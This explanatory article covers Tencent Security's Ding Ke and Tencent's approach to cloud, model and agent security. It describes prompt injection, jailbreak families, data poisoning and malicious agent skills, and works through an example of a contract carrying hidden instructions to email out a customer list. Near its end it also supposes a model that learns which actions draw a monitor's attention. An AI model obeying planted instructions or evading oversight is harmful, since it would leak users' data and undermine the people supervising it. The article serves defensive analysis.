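# Ding Ke of Tencent Security on large-model security and AI in cyber defence

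## Ding Ke's role at Tencent and the idea of digital security immunity

Ding Ke (丁珂) is an executive at Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging app WeChat and some of China's most popular games. Tencent has presented Ding as the head of Tencent Security, the business that sells security products and services to other companies. In 2019 Ding argued that security is both the minimum a company needs to grow and the limit on how far it can grow. In 2020 Ding argued that moving to the cloud was the best answer to the security problems of the digital age. By 2023 Ding was speaking about the opportunities large AI models open for industry and the security problems they bring.

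Ouyang (2019), in the China Daily article *Tencent to open online security platform to companies*, named Ding as a Tencent vice-president. On 8 September 2023, Ding gave a keynote at Tencent's annual conference for business customers as vice-president of Tencent Group and president of Tencent Security, according to *腾讯全球数字生态大会*, an article on the event by the technology news site 雷峰网. Neither article describes Ding's career before 2019.

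The latest firm date for Ding's title is September 2023, and it is unclear whether Ding still holds the post in late 2026. On 15 September 2026 a different Tencent vice-president, Zhu Dianjun, set out the company's approach to AI security at a forum of China's National Cybersecurity Week. 赵 (2026), in *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重*, reported that speech without mentioning Ding. The omission is only weak evidence that Ding has left the post, since Zhu is also Tencent's editor-in-chief and a large company can send any of several vice-presidents to a forum. 第一财经's *腾讯云Agentic SOC开放体验* (2026), a notice of 4 December 2026 about a new Tencent service in which AI agents review security alerts, cites Tencent Security but names no executive.

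Tencent Security grew out of consumer software. Its brochure *产业数字化升级的安全战略官* traces the business back to QQ Doctor, which Tencent released in 2006 to protect home computers, and to a phone equivalent in 2011. In 2018 Tencent reorganised and merged its security businesses, which from then on served companies as well as consumers. On 21 May 2019, ten weeks before Ding's first widely reported argument, Tencent Security adopted the description in the brochure's title, "security strategy officer" for industries going digital.

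Much of what the business sells protects against fraud. In June 2026 it released three AI tools, for protecting accounts and marketing campaigns and for catching financial fraud, according to 财经网's *腾讯风控专家上线WorkBuddy，覆盖账号保护、营销保护与金融反诈场景* (2026). Marketing protection means stopping people from claiming in bulk the discounts a shop meant for ordinary customers. The more traditional products are sold under the cloud brand. Tencent Cloud's *Tencent TCE Security Suite* includes firewalls, server protection, data auditing, encryption key management, and bastion hosts, which are guarded gateways that administrators must pass through to reach important machines. Tencent gives banks, online shops and government bodies as examples of who needs such products.

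Tencent Security sells security to others, while a dedicated team in the Tencent Engineering Group protects the company's own products, according to Tencent's *Data Security*. The division is not clear-cut in practice, because Tencent Security has also taken credit for protecting Tencent's own video-meeting service.

### Large models, agents and the word anquan

In the Chinese tech industry, "large model" usually means a large general-purpose AI model, such as one that reads and writes text. Tencent's is called Hunyuan. When Tencent opened it to industry in September 2023, Dowson Tong, the head of the company's cloud and industry group, said it had more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had been trained on more than two trillion tokens, or fragments of text.

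The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts to achieve its goals (quoted in 杨, 2024, *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议*, a set of slides on agent security). Read literally, this definition includes a thermostat. The industry now uses the term more narrowly, for a model that uses tools and takes actions, such as running code or sending messages. The difference matters to a security team because an attacker who misleads an agent may cause it to delete a database, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

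The word *anquan* (安全) is harder to translate because it covers both security, which is protection from attackers, and safety, which is freedom from harm of any origin. The overlap affects English translations. In Ouyang, Ding talks about "safety ability" and Tencent hopes to become a "safety strategy officer", although the subject is network attacks and fraud. The overlap also appears in conference programmes. In *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕,业内大咖谈AI时代“数字安全格局”*, which covered a Chinese internet security conference of August 2023, 马 (2023) used the same word for data leaks, false information and the possibility of AI escaping control with catastrophic results. In Zhu's speech of 2026, *anquan* included both a filter against malicious instructions to a model and a filter against harmful content.

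A Chinese headline about "AI anquan" may be about stolen data, offensive output or a machine that its makers can no longer control, and readers can tell which only from the context. Ding's statements of 2019 and 2020 are about attackers, fraud and the cost of defending against them. They have no bearing on whether a very capable AI system would pursue its own aims.

### Security as the floor and the ceiling of growth

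On 30 July 2019, at a security summit in Beijing, Tencent announced that it would open its security platform to corporate customers. Ding told the audience that security is the bottom line for a company seeking growth and also the ceiling on its development.

The bottom line is the more familiar idea, since a payment service that loses its customers' money, or a hospital that loses its records, has no business left to expand. The ceiling is the idea that security also limits how much business a company can take on. A lender that cannot tell honest applicants from fraudsters has to lend slowly, to few people, with many manual checks. If it gets better at telling them apart, it can lend to more people at the same level of loss. On this view, a company that spends too little on security will hit a limit on its growth well before any disaster.

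The best concrete example at the summit came from Tong, not Ding. Tencent and Huaxia Bank had developed an online lending product, for which Tencent built the system that assesses risk and handles the loans. Tencent claimed that the system cut borrowers' financing costs by 50 percent. The example fits the ceiling argument well, but Ouyang gives no baseline for the figure, and a new lending system changes many things besides fraud control, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from security.

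Ding advised companies that wanted to go digital faster to buy security rather than build it, calling "turning to mature platforms and seeking industry experiences" the best choice. Tencent had a commercial interest in this advice, as it was opening such a platform that day. It already had more than 20 security solutions built with partners, which by its own account brought in 26 percent of its security product sales. That interest does not make the advice wrong. Most companies cannot hire a good security team, and the few people who could staff one have better offers. But the Huaxia case supports the claim that security limits growth much more strongly than it supports buying a platform.

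The ceiling is also less rigid than the image suggests, because a company can grow past what it can defend. It is then exposed, and either suffers harm later or gets lucky. Ding's speech the following year was partly about that situation.

### The case for the cloud

On 11 September 2020, Ding spoke at the next edition of the summit, which was held online during the pandemic. He called the cloud the main battleground between attackers and defenders, and said that moving to it was the best answer to the security problems of the digital age. *聚焦新基建 腾讯发布云原生安全体系 助力客户备战云上“主战场”* (2020), published by the trade news site 通信世界网, covers the speech but reads very much like company text, so its figures are best taken as Tencent's own.

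Ding argued that companies should move to the cloud despite the attacks there, and solve its security problems with the cloud's own methods. The example was Tencent Meeting, the company's video-call service. After its users surged in February 2020, the service passed ten million daily users within two months of launch. It added more than 100,000 cloud servers in eight days and went through more than 20 versions in 100 days. According to the article, if protection falls behind growth of that kind, the business is left undefended. No team could have protected those servers one at a time, but protection built into the platform can cover each new server as it is added.

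"Cloud-native" is the industry's word for this, and Tencent Security used the summit to launch a cloud-native protection system with five parts:

- Governance runs from identifying risks through monitoring and response to recovery.
- Data security finds a company's sensitive data, sets rules for it and encrypts it.
- Application security puts checks into every stage of software development and manages containers, the sealed packages in which much modern software runs.
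- Network security combines protective services delivered over the cloud with control of the boundary between the platform and its tenants.
- Computing security appears in the list, but the article does not describe it.

Customers would pay for what they used, and the protection would grow and shrink with their business. Ding said the aim was to make security affordable, easy to use and reliable.

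Some of the case for the cloud is strong, because a large provider has defences that a mid-sized manufacturer with two IT staff can't match. It can repair a flaw in its underlying systems once for everybody, whereas a thousand companies would each have to notice the flaw and act. It can also absorb a flood of junk traffic that would knock a single firm offline. It can afford specialists. Tencent counted more than 3,500 security staff in 2020 and over a million cloud customers to share their cost. A large provider can also pay outside auditors to check its work, and Tencent Cloud's *Best Practices* lists several certifications of that kind, along with more than 50 separate data-centre zones in 26 regions.

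Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under an arrangement they call shared responsibility. In Tencent Cloud's version, Tencent secures the buildings, the hardware, the platform and the products it supplies. The customer is responsible for securing its own applications and data, using the cloud products correctly, protecting its accounts and setting their permissions.

Tencent Cloud's description of the customer's duties hardly changes whether a company rents bare computing power, a ready-made platform for building software, or finished software, even though the provider runs more of the system at each step. In all three cases, the customer is responsible for accounts, permissions and data. Only customers who rent bare computing power have the explicit extra duty of continuous monitoring and operation.

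IBM's *云集安全 智赢威胁*, promotional material based on its 2020 study of data breaches, named stolen or compromised login details and badly configured cloud services as the most common causes of malicious breaches. It put the average cost of a breach at 3.86 million dollars. IBM also sells security products, so it has a reason to make the cloud sound dangerous. Still, if its ranking is even roughly right, the most common causes are largely the customer's responsibility. Moving to the cloud removes the problem of unpatched servers on the customer's premises, but it leaves or even worsens the problem of administrators who reuse passwords.

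Tencent sells cloud services and was defending their safety before Ding's 2020 speech. In a December 2017 white paper on data security, its cloud arm, 腾讯云, said that data in the cloud was no less safe than data stored locally. Ding's "best answer" is a much bigger claim, since it ranks the cloud above every alternative for every kind of company. He is probably right about small firms without a security team. For a large bank with its own specialists and data centres, the answer depends on what it would be moving and how well it manages accounts, and Ding gave no comparison of breach rates that would settle the question. Relying on the cloud also concentrates risk, because a serious flaw at one provider affects all its customers at once.

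### Digital security immunity

Three years later Tencent Security had a new phrase, *shuzi anquan mianyili* (数字安全免疫力), or digital security immunity, meaning an organisation's built-in ability to resist, detect and recover from attacks. It was using the phrase by 7 September 2023, when it agreed with Topsec, a Chinese firewall maker, to build Tencent's information about current threats into Topsec's products. Tencent Security presented the deal as a way to build immunity at the edge of a company's network.

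The next day it proposed, for the first time, what it called a security measurement system to help companies build this immunity. It argued that companies had to rebuild their security for an age of intelligent machines and needed something more flexible, more elastic and easier to extend. Ding's keynote that day was on a related theme, rebuilding how companies measure security. 雷峰网's summaries use the word "immunity" when describing Tencent Security's announcement, and mention Ding by name in connection with measurement.

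Those summaries give the aim of the measurement system but not its scales, which largely determine whether such a scheme works. Security is hard to measure because a year without incidents can mean good defences or merely that nobody attacked. Useful measures would have to avoid this ambiguity, for instance by timing how long a team takes to notice a planted intruder or to restore its systems from backups. A score based on the number of security products a company has installed would be easier to produce but would mostly measure spending. Customers have good reason to ask which kind of score they are getting when the firm that designs it also sells the remedies.

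The controls that Tencent Cloud describes for its own staff are not the immunity framework itself, but they illustrate what resisting, detecting and recovering involve when a password is stolen. If an attacker tricks an employee into typing a password into a fake login page, the attacker still needs a second proof of identity to reach internal systems. An attacker who gets that too has only the permissions that the employee's job requires, and no employee may hold two roles that are meant to check each other, such as creating a request and approving it. To reach the machines that run live services, the attacker has to pass through a bastion host, which requires separate authorisation and two proofs of identity again. Everything done there goes into a central log. Automatic rules search the log for odd behaviour and raise an alert, which someone then has to act on.

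Encryption helps less here than its prominence in most lists of protections suggests, because the system decrypts data for authorised users and the attacker now looks like one. Narrow account permissions and a fast response limit the damage. This example concerns Tencent's own employees. If the same theft happens at a customer, the customer must already have set up the narrow permissions itself and have someone monitoring its systems.

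Security engineers have long called this arrangement defence in depth, meaning several barriers in a row, so that if one fails, the others still work. Tencent used the term in its 2017 white paper, and Zhu used it in 2026 for the protection of AI agents. The idea that security should be part of the organism also predates 2023. Qi An Xin, a rival Chinese security company, had been promoting "endogenous security" since 2019. *政企实施网络安全的“三部曲”* (李, 2021) explains this as building security capabilities into the computing environment.

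Defence in depth describes where the barriers stand, which can leave out recovery and learning from attacks. The immunity metaphor emphasises both, because an immune system changes after an infection and responds faster the next time. It also illustrates the danger of overreaction, since an immune system that reacts to everything harms the body, much as a security team overwhelmed by false alarms misses the real one. These are decent reasons to use the metaphor, though a careful engineer would have drawn the same lessons without it. Measurement is the more substantial addition, if the scales are good.

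The comparison with biological immunity doesn't hold for human attackers, who can buy the same firewall as their target, set it up in a private laboratory and practise until something gets through. A virus changes at random, and the body's memory of last year's strain often helps against this year's.

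## How large models and AI agents are attacked and protected

Ding spoke about the security problems of large models in his September 2023 keynote, but it is unclear which problems he meant. Fuller statements by him, whether from the World AI Conference, Tencent's own forums or interviews, are hard to find. The most detailed recent account from a Tencent vice-president is Zhu Dianjun's September 2026 speech, which 赵 reported. Zhu described protections for a model's training, inference (running the finished model to get answers) and application (the products built on it), as well as a separate set of defences for agents. These are Zhu's views and not necessarily Ding's.

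### Training data and model files

A large model is trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text that trains the model to respond harmfully to certain questions, such as by recommending a specific piece of unsafe software whenever a programmer asks about a certain task. This is hard to detect later because the model behaves normally on every other question.

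Training data can also leak, and it may include customer records or unpublished documents. An intruder can copy it from the company's servers, or the finished model can repeat passages it memorised.

Tencent's main protection at this stage is isolation. According to Zhu, its engineers separate the computing resources so that the data used for training, cleaning and inference do not mix. This is meant to keep training data and model files from leaking. Someone who breaks into a server that answers users' questions should then have no route to the training data.

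Isolation protects much less against poisoning, because the company itself collects the poisoned text and brings it into the isolated environment. Data cleaning has to catch that text, but Zhu mentioned cleaning only as one of the stages to keep separate. Isolation also can't stop a model from reciting a phone number it memorised. To prevent that, the developer has to remove the number before training or filter the model's answers.

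The model file is the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief who copies it can run the model without paying, weaken its refusals with further training, and search it for flaws offline for months without setting off an alarm. The file is also exposed while the model is in use, because it has to be loaded into the computer's memory.

Zhu said that Tencent runs inference in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware that other software on the machine cannot read. This is a good way to protect both the model and users' questions from an intruder on that machine or a dishonest administrator. But the hardware does not check the text it processes, so malicious requests get the same protection as honest ones. It also cannot stop a customer from asking the model many questions and training a copy on the answers.

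### Exposed servers

Many Chinese organisations run models on their own machines, outside these protections. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a cheap, capable model that anyone could download, and government bodies and state-owned companies rushed to install it. Qi An Xin (奇安信, 2025) reported in the February 2025 issue of its magazine that 88.9 percent of privately deployed large models were open to the internet without authentication. Anyone who found such a server could use the model freely, and might be able to take data, interrupt the service or delete the model's files.

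The figure probably overstates the problem among privately deployed models, because it comes from a Qi An Xin platform that maps machines on the public internet and can't count servers on companies' internal networks. It is also nearly two years old, and Qi An Xin sells the remedy. Still, a missing password is such a basic fault that even a much smaller share would be worrying.

Visibility, one of Zhu's four principles for agents, applies here too. It means finding out what the organisation is running. A security team can't put a password on a server it doesn't know about, and an employee can set up a model on a spare machine in an afternoon. The episode gives some support to Ding's earlier argument that companies without security specialists do better on a large provider's platform, although a customer can leave a rented cloud server open just as easily.

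### Prompt injection and the application firewall

Some attacks on language models arrive as ordinary text, so a password does not stop them. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached document as one long piece of text, with no firm boundary between commands and material to work on. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. That text can come from a web page or an email that somebody else wrote, so the user may be the victim. In jailbreaking, a related practice, the user is usually the one trying to get the model to break its rules.

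Some models have resisted these attacks poorly. Qi An Xin cited security research in which DeepSeek failed 86 percent of prompt-injection tests and produced offensive, discriminatory or harmful content 68 percent of the time. The researchers tested a model from early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about DeepSeek's current models.

At the application stage, Tencent relies on a large-model application firewall, which checks a model's inputs and outputs. Zhu said it guards against prompt injection, misuse of computing power, unauthorised use of interfaces and floods of traffic. Separate risk-control systems filter harmful content.

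Filters are best at catching attacks that resemble earlier ones, but new attacks keep appearing. *Time for an AI Health Check?* (2025), an article by Tencent's AI security laboratory Zhuque Lab, lists jailbreaks that work on many models: DAN in 2023, Best of N in 2024, and Echo Chamber and PROMISQROUTE in 2025. Best of N is a serious problem for any filter because the attacker tries many variations of a request until one works. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

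So the firewall has to react to repeated attempts as well as to the wording of each request, for example by suspending an account after several suspicious requests. That makes attacks harder, but an attacker with many accounts can spread the attempts among them.

Misuse of computing power is easier to contain. Every answer from a large model costs money to produce, so a thief with a stolen access key can run up a large bill. A flood of very long requests can also slow the service for everybody. A cap on each account's use limits both kinds of damage, but it won't reveal a thief who stays below it, and a cap that is too low will also hurt honest heavy users.

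### Agents, permissions and add-ons

The harm a misled agent can do depends largely on its permissions. Companies are tempted to grant broad permissions because an agent that can search the whole mail archive and run any command is more useful than one that keeps asking for approval. Agents also need passwords or access keys, which developers sometimes leave in plain text where an intruder or a misled agent can find them.

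Attackers can also reach an agent through its add-ons. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to software and data. Others use skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that equip an agent for a particular task. Tencent Zhuque Lab calls skills the main way agents gain abilities, and links their spread to the sudden popularity of the open-source agent OpenClaw in early 2026. Installing a skill is more like installing a program than opening a document. The agent treats the skill's text as instructions to follow, so an attacker who writes a malicious skill doesn't need to trick the agent.

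Zhu described three lines of defence for agents. The technical line is a sandbox, a closed environment with clear limits on what the agent may do, which blocks abnormal operations as they happen. The managerial line requires separate authorisation for each tool and a record of the agent's operations. Zhu said this prevents plain-text keys and uncontrolled permissions. For compliance, Tencent's security team works with suppliers to check the risks of third-party add-ons.

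The sandbox is the most dependable of these, because it works even when the model has been completely fooled. It can stop an agent from deleting a database outside its limits, but not from taking a harmful action within them, such as paying a permitted amount to the wrong person.

Separate authorisation for each tool narrows the limits further, but an employee who gets forty requests a day will soon approve them without reading. The supplier checks work well for established software firms with a reputation to protect, but less well for a skill that an anonymous programmer posted on a public site. A skill that was harmless when Tencent checked it can also become harmful with its next update.

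### A document with hidden instructions

Suppose an employee in a purchasing department asks an agent to summarise a supplier's contract and email the summary to a colleague. The contract file contains an instruction for the agent, invisible on the page, to attach the company's customer list to the email and send a copy to an outside address.

The protections in training and inference don't stop this attack. Nobody has poisoned the model or stolen its file, and the trusted hardware processes the whole contract, including the hidden line.

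The application firewall is the first barrier that could help, provided it checks everything the agent reads, including the contract. The employee's typed request is innocent, so checking that alone would not reveal the attack. The firewall must also extract the contract's text as the model will receive it, which can differ from what a person sees on the screen.

Current agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. Tencent Zhuque Lab tested DeepSeek Harness against it in 14,560 runs, varying the wording of the attack, the way the file presented it, and the skills involved. (A harness is the software around a model that supplies it with files and tools.) Success rates were high for attacks that used hidden Unicode characters, which a computer reads but a person can't see. They were also high for malicious skills and for "fake completions", text that makes it look as if the agent has finished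 its task and should start on the next one. With so many runs, these results are unlikely to be due to luck. But the lab tested only one product, using attacks it chose itself, and Tencent competes with DeepSeek in AI models.

If the hidden line gets past the firewall, the outcome depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can't open the customer list can't send it. If it can open the list but can email only colleagues, the sandbox blocks the outside message. Either restriction stops the leak without anyone having to recognise the attack. But if the agent can open the list and can also email outsiders because the purchasing department often writes to suppliers, sending an attachment to an outside address is normal behaviour, and there is no obvious reason for the sandbox to block it.

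The system might then ask the employee to approve the email. The employee has a fair chance of noticing the problem if the request shows the address and the attachment, but not if it reads only "send email?", since the employee did ask for an email. The compliance line doesn't apply, because a contract isn't an add-on. The record of the agent's operations will later help investigators work out what happened, but it won't undo the theft of the list.

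The best protection against this attack is for the company to decide in advance that an agent which reads documents from strangers can't both open confidential files and send messages outside the company. The drawback is that somebody in the purchasing department will have to send those emails by hand.

### What Chinese tests have found

Tencent Zhuque Lab has produced much of Tencent's published evidence on these risks. The lab dates from 2019 and belongs to Tencent's Security Platform Department. Its description of itself does not mention Ding, and it is unclear whether the department reports to him, so its findings are best credited to the lab alone. The lab has helped Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several open-source projects fix serious flaws, and they have publicly acknowledged its help. According to ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report*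 (2024), the lab also co-wrote the institute's report on the security and ethics of large models with Tencent's Hunyuan team, a school at Tsinghua University and a laboratory at Zhejiang University.

The lab's best-known tool is A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), an open-source platform for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Companies can use it to check their AI systems for known weaknesses, including flaws in the software a model runs on, unsafe MCP tools, and vulnerability to jailbreaks. In June 2026 the lab added a package that lets developers run a lighter set of attacks on an agent before they launch it. A tool like this is most useful to companies that can't afford a team of testers. But a clean result can give false comfort, because it means only that the attacks in the tool's collection failed.

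In September 2025 the lab scanned thousands of MCP projects and found more than 4,000 security issues. This shows that flaws in these tools are common, but it is much weaker evidence of how dangerous they are. One badly written project can account for dozens of issues, and an issue may be anything from a careless setting to a flaw that gives attackers access. In April 2026 the lab published a scan of 50,000 skills and concluded in the headline that the threat persists. The two scans covered different kinds of add-on, so they can't show whether security improved in between.

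A public test of Chinese models in 2025 covered a wider range of faults. Testers found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large models, according to the business news site 36Kr. The other 104 were of kinds that could occur in software without AI, so a company that buys a model firewall but neglects ordinary software repairs leaves many flaws unfixed. The totals do not show which models were safest, because testers find more flaws where they spend more time.

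Nearly all the companies that describe these risks also sell protection against them. In November 2025, Hu Zhenquan, president of 360 Digital Security Group, warned a conference in Wuzhen about data leaks and malicious misuse of data (China Daily, 2025). The company released a white paper with its own solutions at around the same time. It is mildly reassuring that such rivals agree with Tencent about the main risks, but they all benefit when customers are worried. Customers can at least check for a missing password or a hidden instruction themselves.

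### Chinese rules and the risks outside them

Chinese developers also have legal duties, many of them about content. China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to use training data from lawful sources. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms.

In a more specific technical document issued in February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee tells developers to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. This is a reasonable way to keep offensive material out of a model, but it does little against poisoning, because an attacker may need far less text than that, and the planted text can look harmless. The double meaning of *anquan* (safety and security) matters in practice, since a developer can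 satisfy a rule about safe content and still have a security problem.

The revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Li (2026) writes in *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives* that it introduced a framework for AI security for the first time and set a higher bar for the industry. The law's new article on AI is quite general. It mostly commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision, and it leaves the tests developers must run to more detailed rules. No comment by Ding on any of these rules has come to light, and it is unclear which standards, if any, Tencent helped to write.

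Some risks come from what a model can do for its users, even when nobody has attacked it. On 4 November 2026 Tencent released Hy4, an open-source model, and said it had limited the cybersecurity material in the model's training to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reports that Tencent also aimed to reduce misuse in harmful biological research. Tencent had good reason to act during training, because its firewall can't screen how people use a model they have downloaded and run on their own machines.

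It is unclear how well this works. Tencent said that it had removed the model's hacking abilities, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026), which is a stronger claim than saying that it had limited the training data. Defensive and offensive knowledge overlap, since a programmer who can fix a flaw usually understands how to exploit it. Users can also download the model and train it further on material Tencent left out. Tencent promised to publish its safety evaluations in a system card along with the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. It also said that Hy4's biological abilities were well below the threshold for high risk.

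Tencent's chief AI scientist, Vince Yao Shunyu, nevertheless warned that AI would soon reach a critical threshold in biology, which could speed up drug discovery but also raise the risk of bioweapons and new pandemics. BigGo Finance also mentioned an AI safety report, backed by large Chinese technology companies, that raised concerns about models' growing ability to design pathogens.

Neither Zhu's defences nor the limits on Hy4's training data directly address a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Chinese researchers' frameworks can accommodate this problem, however. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, 贾, 张, 陈 and colleagues (2026) trace the risks of language models to two sources, the model's internal complexity and its interactions with the outside world. Most of the protections Zhu described address the second source.

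Some of these defences would still help if the unintended aim came from the model itself. A sandbox that stops an agent from sending out a customer list will stop it whether the idea came from a hidden line in a contract or from the model's training. The firewall would help less, because it looks for malicious input and there may be none. The record of operations is useful only if someone reads it with this possibility in mind, and a capable model might learn which actions attract attention. To test for unintended aims, testers would have to give the model chances to misbehave when it appears that nobody is watching, rather than attack it with hidden text.

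## AI in cyberattacks and in defence

Criminals and security teams also use AI as a tool, whether or not the system under attack contains a model. No statement by Ding on this subject has come to light, whether a warning about attackers' use of AI or a call to counter it with AI. The attributed and dated statements are by other people. Ding may well have made one too, because the subject is popular with security executives and his 2023 keynote dealt with large models.

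One of them is Tencent's founder, Pony Ma. Pandaily's *Chinese Criminal Gangs Lead the World in Data Theft Through AI* reports that Ma made the claim in its title in about 2018 and promised to open Tencent's technology to others fighting online crime. Fu Lei of the Chinese security company 永信至诚 told a Hong Kong forum in March 2026 that "AI against AI" was becoming the new normal, 环球网 reported in *永信至诚付磊：AI安全需筑牢整体防线*. Zhu's speech of September 2026 mentioned Tencent products for detecting suspicious network traffic and controlling access, but 赵 reported them as protection for AI agents, not as defence against attackers' AI.

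### What attackers gain

To break into a system through its software, an attacker first has to find a flaw, such as a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. The attacker then has to exploit it by building an input that turns the flaw into access or control. Exploiting a flaw is often harder than finding one, because many flaws only crash a program and a serious intrusion usually takes several steps in a row. A model that can read code, run a test and try again after an error can help with both tasks.

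In *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略*, Chinese researchers 方, 时, 王 and colleagues (2021) expected AI to enable precisely targeted malicious code, automated floods of junk traffic, and lifelike social engineering (tricking people rather than machines). They expected later attacks to adapt to their surroundings and evolve.

In early 2024 Microsoft said it had not yet seen any especially novel attack that used AI, according to *打造强大安全护盾* (2026), a guide by the American network-equipment maker Cisco. At the time, well-resourced hacking groups were using language models to research satellite communications, translate technical documents, help with code and plan deceptive messages. By early 2026 the leading AI companies were worried enough to restrict access to their most advanced models.

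Fraud can succeed without a software flaw. In 2024 a finance employee at a Hong Kong company transferred 25 million dollars on instructions from people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues on a video call. AI had generated all of their faces and voices, according to *从195元螃蟹到“数字人张颂文”*, a trade newsletter by datayuan. The employee could have stopped the fraud by calling the officer back on a known number.

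In a much smaller but perhaps more telling case from the same newsletter, a shopper ate six crabs, used AI to fake a video in which they had all arrived dead, and got a refund of 195 yuan. The police punished the shopper. Faking a video is evidently now easy enough to be worth doing for the price of a meal, and a shop can't investigate every claim of that size. According to datayuan, AI has also made fake accounts easier to produce, because the people who run them no longer need to spend weeks posting to make each one look human.

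It is harder to say how much AI adds to crime overall. A white paper that Tencent's game security team helped to write put China's underground market in games, including cheats and illicit accounts, at more than 10 billion yuan, according to 钛媒体's *2025游戏安全白皮书* (2026). The white paper also concluded that AI was profoundly changing attack and defence in games. But cheats and stolen accounts are much older than large models, so the total does not measure AI's share.

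### Detecting fraud

Tencent also uses AI against fraud. Its product for banks starts from a large model that contains what Tencent has learned from more than a decade of fighting online crime. A bank supplies a few examples, and the system trains and installs a custom model without human help. Tencent Cloud (2025) said in a press release that this cut the work from two weeks to two days and improved fraud detection by 20 percent, as measured by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic.

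KS measures how well a scoring system separates honest customers from fraudsters. It is the largest difference, across all cut-off scores, between the share of fraudsters the bank would reject and the share of honest customers it would reject. If the best cut-off rejects 60 percent of fraudsters and 20 percent of honest customers, KS is 0.40, and a 20 percent improvement would raise it to 0.48. That would be a useful gain, but a bank may use a different cut-off, and Tencent Cloud gave no starting value.

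In one of its success stories, Tencent says that a credit card centre "successfully detected 0.2% of fraudsters among loan applicants" and has avoided losses of 260 million yuan since 2023. Tencent presumably meant that 0.2 percent of applicants turned out to be fraudsters, since the literal wording would mean that the centre missed 99.8 percent of fraudsters.

The market research firm Forrester judged nine sellers of fraud protection in the Asia-Pacific region on 20 criteria and named Tencent a leader. Forrester apparently did not test all nine products against the same fraudsters.

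Accuracy figures can mislead when a detector is looking for something rare. *专题2：人工智能安全*, a set of Zhejiang University lecture slides by 冀, cites research in which machine learning detected scam calls with up to 90 percent accuracy. If one call in 100 is a scam, a program that labels every call honest is 99 percent accurate but detects no scams. Security teams have the same problem with intrusions, which are even rarer.

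### Sorting alerts with Agentic SOC

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. Its detectors flag unusual logins, file transfers and other events. For each one, an analyst has to check whose account was involved, what else ran on the machine, and whether the outside address has appeared in other attacks. Often the cause is harmless, such as an employee logging in on holiday or a badly written backup script.

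Tencent's Agentic SOC, which opened to users in December 2026, uses AI agents to review alerts and investigate incidents around the clock. For each case, the agents return a verdict of compromised, suspicious or normal, with a report that people can check. The only description of the product available so far is Tencent's own, in a short notice carried by 第一财经. The notice contains no error rates, no comparison with human analysts and no list of the logs that the agents read.

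Such a product has to catch intrusions without raising too many false alarms. Suppose a company records 100,000 events a day, of which 20 are real intrusions. Its detector catches 19 of them and wrongly flags about 1 percent of the harmless events, or roughly 1,000. Under 2 percent of the flags are then real intrusions. Checking every flag at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

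Now an agent reads the flags first. It dismisses 95 percent of the false flags, leaving 50, and wrongly dismisses one of the real ones, leaving 18. People have about 68 flags to read instead of 1,019, and 26 percent of them are real. They can finish in a little over 11 hours, but the company now misses two intrusions a day instead of one.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what the company did before. If 21 analysts read every flag, the agent saves money but makes security slightly worse. Few companies have 21 analysts, though. A team that could read only 68 of the original flags, picked at random, would find about one real intrusion a day, compared with 18 when the agent picks. Real teams do better than chance because they start with the most alarming flags, but probably not 18 times better.

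The "suspicious" verdict lets the agent avoid guessing, but an agent that uses it for every hard case will save little time. The worst mistake is to call a real intrusion normal, and although the agent's report can be checked, few people will open the report on a normal event unless the company makes a habit of it. In the example, the agent clears 951 flags a day. If one of those is a mistake, an analyst who rereads 50 at random has about a 5 percent chance of finding it that day, and about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one such mistake in a month. That is too late for the first intrusion but soon enough to correct an agent that keeps making the same error.

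The agent also can't sort alerts the detector didn't raise. *人工智能赋能网络空间安全* (陈, 李, 孟 and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-driven attacks as increasingly stealthy and quick to change. If such attacks cut the number the detector catches from 19 to ten, even the best possible agent can identify only those ten.

### Testing one's own systems with Wujing

Defenders can also look for their own weaknesses before anyone else does. In a penetration test, a company lets testers attack its systems. The testers list what an outsider can reach, look for flaws, try to exploit them, and report how far they got. Good testers are expensive, so a company may test once a year while changing its software every week. MIT researchers are working on AI that imitates attackers to test a network's defences, which they call "artificial adversarial intelligence" (MIT's *3 Questions*, 2025).

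Tencent Cloud launched its own autonomous AI penetration-testing product, Wujing (无境), on 4 September 2026. According to 证券时报's *腾讯云推出AI自主渗透测试产品“无境”* (2026), it has four main uses: checking systems before they go live, testing them continuously, preparing for attack-and-defence drills, and searching for flaws in business logic. Customers use it online without installing anything. They share a cluster of servers, but Tencent keeps each customer's data separate.

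Finding flaws in business logic is the most interesting of these uses, because ordinary scanners are bad at it. For example, a shop's website might return a coupon when a customer cancels an order, but return it twice if the customer clicks quickly. Each request looks valid and no software is out of date, so a scanner that checks for known flaws finds nothing. To find the flaw, a tester has to understand what a coupon is for, and a language model has some chance of doing that.

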